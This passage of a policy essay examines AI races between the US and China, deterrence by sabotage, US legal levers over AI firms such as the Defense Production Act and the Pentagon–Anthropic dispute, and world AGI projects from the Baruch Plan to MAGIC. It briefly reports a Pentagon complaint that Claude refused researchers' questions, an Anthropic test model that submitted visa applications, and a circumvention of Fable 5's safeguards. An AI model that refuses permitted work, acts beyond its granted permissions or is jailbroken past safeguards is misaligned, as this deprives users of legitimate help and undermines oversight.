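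A large lead would give the project time to pause, but if the theory is right, it would also give China a reason to attack. From outside, a project that had paused for safety research might look the same as one preparing for a final sprint. The theory also conflicts with the demand for military-grade security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI development from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since the threat of sabotage works only if the project is vulnerable.

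Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could quickly turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis argues that this could happen within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. They answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits.

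Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project a rival destroys, so the threat of attack may give it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to divert resources to defence, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Diverting resources might slow the state down, but a rival that learned of hostile intentions might also attack sooner.

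Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence would probably be temporary. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. If projects also became hard to hack, missiles might be the only credible threat left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in a data centre could lead to nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence is worth pursuing. All these objections count against relying on MAIM to keep the peace, but they don't show that rivals would leave a national project alone.

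### Whether a country gains by racing

The case for a national race to AGI usually appeals to the country's own interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind it:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
- Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
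- Some other country is already racing or is likely to start.

They first accept all four claims for the sake of argument, and argue that racing would still be more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even a winner with well-behaved AI could face a preventive war, misuse of its systems or a gradual loss of human control. They then dispute the claims about a decisive advantage and other countries racing. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and before it got that far, they could steal or copy its model or attack its data centres.

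The table shows their argument as a change in the payoffs of a simple game between two countries. Each number is one country's payoff, and higher is better.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the added risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
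| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the payoffs in the top row, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. With those in the bottom row, it does better by matching its rival's choice, so its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care about the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers, so one third is only an illustration.

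The result depends heavily on how much countries gain from cooperating. If the payoff for neither country racing stayed at 3, racing would be at least as good as holding back for every value of q. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support the higher figure by pointing out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and that states could check and enforce an agreement. They do not estimate how likely such an agreement is, and they take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what.

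If the United States founds a programme to reach AGI first, Chinese officials will have less reason to expect American restraint, and their response may seem to confirm American fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. In 2025 they argued that no such race had begun, citing, among other evidence, that governments were investing relatively little and developers were publishing the weights of many frontier models. The House Homeland Security Committee sees China's publication of weights as a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. Even if the committee is right, a country can compete for users without rushing to AGI.

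How a government presents a merger could affect whether it reduces racing. Brundage warns that too much secrecy would increase the competitive pressure his project is meant to relieve, because outsiders could see a secret project as an attempt to race ahead. A project that published its safety plans and let outsiders confirm when it had paused would give China more reason to hold back than one Congress had funded to win the race.

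## How a government could take control of AI development

To merge its AI companies or hold them all to the same limits, a government would need a way to make them comply. It could buy or seize them, or it could take milder steps, such as bargaining with them as a customer, requiring reports, becoming a shareholder or deciding who gets scarce chips. Most of these measures give the state some say over the work and leave the owners in place, but few could stop rival projects.

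### The milder instruments

Purchasing terms are the mildest form of control, because a company can turn down the sale. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, directed that within 180 days all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). A large buyer can also pressure a company indirectly by telling its other suppliers not to use the company's products.

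Reporting duties show the government what developers are doing but leave decisions to the developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order made AI companies report on their training, their model weights and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Reporting still matters because a government cannot enforce a size limit without knowing who is training what.

A small equity stake can bring more control than a large one. The US government has a large stake in Intel but no seat on its board. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed investor took 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors. The 50 percent public stake that Senator Bernie Sanders proposes could therefore give the government a veto over every major decision, or no control at all if the shares carried no votes.

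A government can also favour one project by helping it get chips and electricity. It might offer public land for a data centre or approve a power connection quickly. This would put other developers at a disadvantage, but to stop them, the government would need the authority to redirect supplies they had already ordered or were already using.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, might provide that power. Its first part, Title I, gives the president three powers over private companies:

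- Priority: a company must fill the government's order before those of other customers.
- Compelled acceptance: a company capable of doing the work must accept the government's contract.
- Allocation: the president can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on the conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

The government routinely uses the first power to buy military supplies, including software. It used the broader powers to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. A company that disobeys an order can face criminal penalties.

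To ration a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced AI chips might well qualify at a time when developers want more of them than suppliers can make.

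Suppose suppliers can deliver a million such chips in a year, and AI companies have already ordered them all. The government then places a priority order for 900,000 on behalf of one project. The suppliers must fill that order first, leaving 100,000 for everyone else. The government has not taken over any company or banned anyone from training models. Other developers could keep using the chips they already had, but if the project tripled its computing power every year, they would soon fall too far behind to build frontier models.

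To stop them immediately, the president would have to apply the allocation power to existing data centres. A company would still own its building and chips, but the government would decide whose models it could train there. Smaller developers, which rent their computing power, would lose access if the government took over the cloud companies' capacity. The Act could therefore change who directs AI development, and make one project exclusive within the United States, without any change of ownership.

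### Why lawyers dispute the Act's reach

Nobody knows whether the courts would allow this. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, as James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, has documented. The power's very broad wording helps the government, but under the "major questions doctrine" the Supreme Court is sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. It recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Companies could argue that Congress passed the Act to supply the armed forces and never meant to let a president close down most of an industry's research. The government could answer that Congress did authorise rationing.

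Lawyers also disagree about whether the government can demand a product that a company does not already make. Some federal agencies believe it can. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. This objection matters less for chips, which companies already make, than for AI models. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that it sells no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein finds both arguments plausible, though the wording on allocation gives the government a somewhat stronger case.

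An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Anthropic could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech by forcing the company to express values it rejects. The Act is a law for getting things made, so a president who wanted to impose new safety training on a company might also face this objection, and one who wanted a company to pause might have to withhold chips.

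Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. As of August 2026, the powers were due to expire on 30 September, so an order issued in December would be valid only if Congress had renewed them. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, but they may be able to place new orders under existing ones.

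A bill to extend the Act to 2031 would allow the president to use the Title I priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The limit may be weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies.

### Buying or seizing a company

The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore probably need a new law. The government could also buy a controlling stake from willing shareholders, but Congress would have to provide the money.

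The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, usually the market price. For a leading AI company, that price includes investors' hopes of enormous future profits. If a company were worth $1 trillion, even a 5 percent stake would cost $50 billion. By comparison, the fund that pays for the Defense Production Act's loans and purchases can carry over only $750 million from one year to the next.

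The parties would also have to agree on a date for valuing the company. If the government first restricted a company's sales and then bought it cheaply, the owners would probably sue for the earlier value. Courts seldom award compensation when a regulation only makes a business less valuable, so a government has a financial reason to prefer rules and contracts to ownership. The government might still owe compensation if it copied the model weights and left the company intact, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, and a company's weights are worth much less if someone else can use them.

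Staff are harder to acquire than chips. A government can take over a data centre, but it cannot force researchers to keep working there. Paying shareholders fair compensation could even encourage researchers to leave, because many own shares in their employer and would suddenly have a lot of money. Others might refuse military work or lack the citizenship needed for a security clearance. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised Chinese laboratory that lost its best researchers could similarly fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's computing power.

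Hiring an existing company to do the work would keep most of its teams and pay arrangements in place. If AI systems take over more of the research, a government would depend less on the goodwill of a few thousand specialists, but those specialists would also be less able to resist if the government misused the project.

### Soft nationalisation

"Soft nationalisation" means that the state gradually gains more control over AI companies while they remain privately owned. Those who expect it think the US government will add one control after another as its security concerns grow, and will take ownership only if everything else fails. They point out that a takeover would be legally difficult and disruptive, and that many American politicians credit private competition for their country's lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner instead predicts a government AGI project.

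The Cairo Review divides the process into stages. The government first obtains information, through reports and tests. It then gains a say over who may use dangerous models, and perhaps over large training runs. Next, it brings the companies into classified work and directs some of their computing capacity. Formal nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint the government or a crisis occurs. The government could move to a later stage after a model shows alarming abilities, officials discover a training run too late, the military comes to depend on AI, or China makes a breakthrough.

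### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the first big test in 2026, did not follow this order. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted his terms by that Friday. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's objection that Congress had not passed the Act to help officials "extort American companies".

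When the deadline came, the government cut ties with Anthropic instead. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", with a six-month transition. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation political theatre and predicted that it would fail in court.

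They were only partly right. Hegseth had made designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court ruled in August that one designation was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the government did not have to show malicious intent, and found no causal connection between the designation and Anthropic's public statements.

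The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse a request during a military operation, which could lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the court found the fear reasonable. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

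The designation does not bar Anthropic from training models or selling them to the public, but Pentagon contractors may have to report where they use its products and stop using them for defence work if the department tells them to. A purchasing decision can therefore do more damage than one would expect from a mild instrument.

The dispute matters for races because Anthropic's rivals were more accommodating. According to Rozenshtein, other leading companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work too. The government thus put a company at a greater disadvantage for keeping a restriction that its competitors had dropped. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that companies cannot keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes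 can lead to such a designation. Government control does not reduce competitive pressure if the government uses it to demand fewer restrictions.

### Access, equity and the White House Accord

The US government became more involved in the release of new models over the summer, mostly by informal means. An executive order rejected licensing for frontier models but created a voluntary process for companies to give officials access 30 days before release. The Cairo Review also describes how the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. This is the clearest example in 2026 of the US government directing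 a company's work without owning any of the company.

People talked about government ownership more than they acted on it. In March, Sam Altman mentioned a government AGI project but did not say who would own it or whether other developers would have to stop. In early June, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies.

The White House Accord of September relies on the companies' cooperation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord's system of audits and board oversight binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six signatories agreed on some dates on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should have minimum standards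 for its internal controls a month later, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These promises are firmer than those in the original accord, but the companies still choose their own auditors.

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has no legal powers of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for a system through which companies would report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders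 warned that they would not tolerate late reports, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

In November the Justice Department set up a similarly named task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud. That job would not give it control over what companies build.

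| Event in 2026 | Ownership | Direction | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Unchanged | Would have let the Pentagon set the terms of use | Unchanged |
| Supply-chain designation | Unchanged | Puts pressure on Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms | Shuts Anthropic out of defence work, but not out of training |
| Voluntary access before release | Unchanged | Companies still decide | Unchanged |
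| Restriction on Fable 5 | Unchanged | The government temporarily limited access | Unchanged |
| Altman's idea of a government AGI project | Left open | Would pass to the government | Left open |
| Altman's 5 percent or Sanders's 50 percent | Would become partly public | Depends on voting rights | Unchanged |
| White House Accord | Unchanged | Companies accept outside auditors | Unchanged |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unchanged | Asks companies for reports | Unchanged |

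These events support the prediction that Washington would seek more influence before it sought ownership, but its measures did not grow steadily stronger. The government threatened to use one of its most forceful laws in February, then chose voluntary arrangements in June and September. Biden's reporting duties, an early step towards control, had already ended in 2025. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any dealings between a government and an AI company can count as a small step towards nationalisation. A legal duty to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model would be a clearer sign, but the June order rejected this for releases.

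Congress may matter more from January. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections and will take over the House. Warren warned in February that using the Defense Production Act against American companies would end its bipartisan support. If she is right, a president who used the act to create a single AI project might have more trouble getting Congress to renew it.

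### How China controls its AI companies

China's government can influence its AI companies at least as strongly. Besides registration rules, government purchasing and access to computing power, The Cairo Review lists Communist Party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, partnerships with state-owned firms and informal instructions from officials. A company that needs approval to register its model and state help to get chips has good reason to follow an official's suggestion even when no law requires it.

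The Chinese government also has reasons not to centralize AI development. China's leading developers depend on skilled young engineers, commercial customers and competition between cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A law passed in 2025 reaffirmed that private firms are an important part of the economy. The government also wants AI used in factories, services and public administration, and a single secretive state laboratory would be poorly suited to spreading it. China therefore has considerable state direction of AI but no exclusive project.

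China differs from the United States largely in the legal limits on its government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue the government and win in one of two courts. A Chinese company would find such open defiance much harder. The Chinese government could probably merge the country's AI developers faster than the US government could merge its own, though it might lose some of the talent and competition that made them successful.

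Each government may also misread the other's measures. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats AI mainly as an advantage to keep from China, Beijing will see every tie between an American company and the US government as part of that effort. Even a safety review could then look like preparation for a national project. Unpredictable American restrictions may also lead foreign customers to choose openly available Chinese models, which Washington cannot withdraw.

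### Arguments that do not depend on a race

Some people want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with races. The security technologist Bruce Schneier supports a public option for AI, which would operate alongside corporate models as a public postal service does alongside private couriers. Everyone would have access to it, the public would have a say in how it was built, and companies would have to offer something better to win customers. Such a project would leave existing competitors in place, and it would become another one if it tried to match the frontier models.

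Bernie Sanders wants the public to share in the wealth that AI creates, but his plan for a fund that would own half of every leading AI company could also affect a race. The fund would profit whichever company won. If its shares carried votes, it could direct the companies without merging them, for example by asking them all to slow down together. The plan would not bind Chinese companies, however, and a fund that depended on AI profits might prefer faster development. Nick Bostrom has explored a different way to spread the gains, in which AI companies stay private but sell shares to people around the world.

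Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects state control altogether. He has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should normally be free to try new technologies without asking the government first. A central authority can be slow, wrong or too close to the firms it favours, and these faults would matter even without a race between countries. Evidence about races would therefore do little to settle his disagreement with Sanders, which is mainly about whether governments or markets serve the public better. Such evidence could still matter to someone who generally shares Thierer's distrust of government but thinks competition makes an AI disaster likely.

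## A single world project with a monopoly

A national project can stop rival developers only where its government has power. A world project could stop them in more countries, because every member state would ban advanced AI development outside one shared organisation. Governments seriously discussed this kind of monopoly for nuclear technology in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

The idea came from a report that consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote for the US State Department early that year. They assumed that inspectors alone could not stop states from secretly making bombs. A United Nations authority would therefore own uranium and other raw materials and carry out every dangerous activity itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no single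 state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the text of his speech, which had four main elements:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and license the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
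- Its inspectors would have free access to member countries. The monopoly would make their work easier, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would obviously be breaking the rules.
- Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.
- The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and share its know-how once the control system was working.

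Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would stay, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram to Washington and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

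In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on bombs throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

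The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. The order of the plan's steps gave him some grounds. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it began with a survey of Soviet resources, during which the United States would keep its bombs and could make more. If the United States then withdrew, it would have learned a great deal about the Soviet programme and given up very little. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same criticism, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

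Soviet officials also feared that inspectors would find targets for an attack, and that the new authority would serve the United States, which had far more allies in the UN.

Historians dispute how sincere either side was. Shane Maddock regards the Baruch Plan as a propaganda ploy, while others think Baruch toughened it partly to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's archive showing that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. This change may have been for show, because a scientific adviser had warned the month before that the Soviet Union looked weak by seeming to oppose verification altogether. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin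 would not have given it up.

People also disagree about how important the veto was. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, says that the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender it. But Wallace and other American critics of Baruch thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided.

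Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning there were more than enough causes to produce it. They think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, and that it might have needed something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or two countries of equal military strength.

### The sequencing problem

The American and Soviet plans would both have left no country with its own nuclear bombs, but each required the other side to give up its advantage first. Disagreement over who goes first can prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides.

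Suppose a completed agreement is worth 10 to each country, and each has to give up an advantage worth 8 along the way. A country that goes first gains 10 if the other follows and loses 8 if it doesn't, so going first is worthwhile only if the chance that the other follows is above 44 percent. If the countries instead take turns giving up their advantages in eight equal steps, neither gets more than one step ahead, so each risks losing only 1 at a time. A 10 percent chance that the other will carry on is then enough to make the next step worthwhile.

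Small steps work best for concessions that a country can take back. If the deal had collapsed, the United States could have built new bombs, but American inspectors would still have known where the Soviet Union's factories were. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

An AI agreement would have a similar difficulty. A country might be able to take back data centres it lends to a world project, but it cannot take back model weights or algorithms once it has handed them over. The United States would therefore have good reason to share its model weights and best algorithms last. China might see this as a repeat of the Baruch Plan, with the Americans keeping their best models until the end while everyone else opened their data centres to inspectors.

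Giving up a lead in AI could also be harder than giving up a lead in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more bombs add little once a country can reliably retaliate against any attack, while AI has no obvious level at which further improvement stops being useful. Private companies also hold most AI technology, and its dangers are harder to see than a destroyed city. But today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their interests are less completely opposed.

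### The MAGIC proposal

The best-known plan for an AI monopoly is the *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with each of its four characteristics.

| Characteristic | What MAGIC would do | Difficulty |
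|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Hold a monopoly on advanced AI, backed by a worldwide ban on other projects | Better algorithms make compute a poorer guide to how capable a model is |
| Safety-focused | Develop AI that is safe by design and easier to understand | Safer designs may be slower to develop and less capable |
| Secure | Work in an isolated facility, with background checks and prison for leaks | Putting all the research in one place could limit new ideas |
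| Collective | Let any country join, and share the benefits among members | Admitting more countries to the research makes secrets harder to keep |

To reduce the last difficulty, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. They would also vet safety research before sharing it, even with members. For example, a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller model could also make the largest models much more powerful.

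Member states would have to make training above the limit illegal and order cloud companies to block it. They would also track advanced chips, and refuse to export chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Finding hidden projects would be a separate problem for inspectors. Specialised AI, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue as before.

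The limit would have to fall over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 4 × 10^24 in three years. The ban would then affect many more companies and universities than it did at the start.

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether the plan is politically feasible or what laws would enforce the ban. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans, which might later become a treaty. They also leave open who would judge whether a system was safe and how members would divide the profits. By contrast, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists political feasibility as its first requirement and at least a short-term monopoly as its second.

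The precedents offered for MAGIC are not very close. One is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but manufacturers could switch to a substitute and no country had to give up a possible military advantage. Another is the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed some of its secrets to the Soviet Union.

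### Later proposals

Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, also favours a world body with primary control of AGI, though he expects "immense challenges". He would have the body build AGI as an "open agency", roughly a set of separate AI systems with limited tasks, rather than a single system with goals of its own.

Under a 2026 proposal, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the computing power used for frontier AI at a few supervised sites, starting with large existing data centres. Research above a compute limit would be illegal anywhere else. If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power.

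A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could pause development or switch off the chips remotely, even if the organisation objected. As a last resort, any state with the means could destroy a site with missiles. New sites would be far from cities to limit deaths.

If 100 members had equal votes and any 30 could shut the project down, it could run only while at least 71 allowed it. One country would find it hard to capture such a project, but 30 members could threaten a shutdown to get their way in a trade dispute. The right to launch missiles is more dangerous. It might deter members from seizing a site, but a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers.

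The proposal takes its early structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, whose strong central executive began work in 1952, about two years after France suggested the idea. This is evidence that countries can pool important industries quickly. However, the Community's six founders were already on the same side in the Cold War, unlike the United States and China, which are rivals today.

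Some recent plans leave much more power with the two leading states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt with no official project. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that agreement, a council, initially the United States and China, approves inspections and sets policy by unanimous vote. Baruch would have objected that each state could block inspections of its own sites. But two rivals may be more willing to sign an agreement that neither can use against the other, and blocking an inspection would itself be a warning to the other side.

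The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports a milder arrangement, in which a US-led body with China as a member would coordinate safety, standards and oversight. The body would oversee AI developers without replacing them.

### Whether an official project should be exempt

MAGIC would be free to train AI above the limit it imposes on everyone else. Critics think this exemption defeats the purpose of the ban. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory is as likely to lose control of it as a company is. If training above the limit is in fact safe, states will want to do it for their own important projects. The critics also think people will accept a ban with no exceptions more readily than one that exempts a favoured group.

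Supporters of a monopoly can reply that the danger depends partly on how a project behaves, and that a project without rivals has time to be careful. MAGIC would first try to match the abilities of existing models with systems that it could prove safe. It would then slowly build more capable ones, and if it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

This reply works if patience greatly reduces the risk. If a hurried project had a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster and a patient one had a 3 percent chance, it could make sense to let only the patient one continue. If the figures were 90 and 80 percent, nobody should continue. No one knows which pair is closer to the truth.

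The reply also assumes that the project would go slowly once it was free to do so. MAGIC would attract members by promising them a share of new medicines and economic growth. Governments that had closed their own AI companies in return might grow impatient, and their demands could replace the pressure from competitors. The project's leaders would have to disappoint them, perhaps for years, whenever the evidence of safety was poor. The leaders would also need to find the dangers while their systems were still weak enough to control, and some dangers may appear only in stronger systems.

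Another reason for an official project is that a regulator may need to do its own research. Baruch wanted his proposed international authority to research atomic explosives because he thought it could not recognise illegal work unless it knew more than anyone else. An AI authority might likewise need to study new algorithms to know when to lower the compute limit. That would justify research and small experiments, but not necessarily training the most powerful model in the world.

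Some plans narrow the exemption. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, only an international laboratory could develop "very high-risk" AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. This answers much of the objection, provided someone can tell the two levels of risk apart before building the system. *A Narrow Path* would instead prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years while countries built stable institutions and researchers worked out how to keep advanced AI under human control.

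A middle level of risk does not always require a monopoly, either. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* sets two thresholds. Above the lower one, the "danger threshold", any developer must show that it is following the required safeguards. Above the higher one, the moratorium applies. A monopoly would improve on this only if competing developers could not be trusted to follow the safeguards, or if having several developers made an accident or theft much more likely.

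### If a major power stays out

A monopoly also gives a project time only until an outsider catches up. Suppose the project is 12 months ahead of a country that has refused to join, and it slows to a quarter of its former speed. The outsider closes the gap by nine months every year and catches up after 16 months. If export controls halve the outsider's speed, catching up takes four years. If the project stops completely and the controls fail, catching up takes one year.

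The effect therefore depends on which countries stay out. A country without its own chip industry would struggle to build frontier models if every supplier refused to sell to it. China would be slower without foreign chips, but it has capable developers and is trying to make more chips at home, so export controls may become less effective. If the United States stayed out, the ban would not cover the leading companies, and the world project would be another competitor in the race.

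Members could also try to force the outsider to join. The 2026 computing proposal would have countries such as France and Britain warn in advance that they might respond to AGI development outside a cooperative framework. They would start with measures such as market restrictions and cyberattacks, and consider missile strikes only if these failed. People made similar suggestions in the 1940s. In 1949, for example, the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to threaten to destroy Soviet nuclear facilities with atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan.

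The United States never made that threat. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a public tired of war, too few bombs, poor information about where to drop them, and the likelihood that the Soviet army would invade Western Europe in response. Large data centres are easier to find than secret Soviet factories were, but attacking one in China or the United States would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

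A treaty could avoid some of this danger by taking effect only after both the United States and China had joined. Neither country would then have to stop while the other continued, but either could prevent the project from starting by refusing to join.

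## Joint projects run by groups of states

A group of friendly states could start a joint project without waiting for the United States and China to agree. The two common models for this are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

### How CERN works

European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest physics experiments alone. More than 20 member states now pay for it, and richer countries contribute more but get no extra votes. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, each member sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has only one vote. Decisions generally need a simple majority. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them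 generally available.

Members can be this open because they lose little by sharing. In 2012 CERN discovered the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had sought for decades, and no government gained power over its neighbours as a result. But if an AI laboratory published a better way to train models, every competitor could use it. Persuading the United States to accept equal votes would also be hard, because it would have 5 percent of the votes in a project with 20 members even if it supplied most of the chips.

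These problems are smaller for a laboratory that only studies safety. Chatham House suggests that such a laboratory could do work that companies have little reason to fund, such as building tools for auditing models. It would still need access to the most capable models, which companies might not grant unless the law required it. It could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they are better placed to notice new risks.

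### A European "CERN for AI"

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a European institution that both builds and studies advanced models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) estimates that this would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money, and the institution would earn some itself by licensing technology and renting out computing power.

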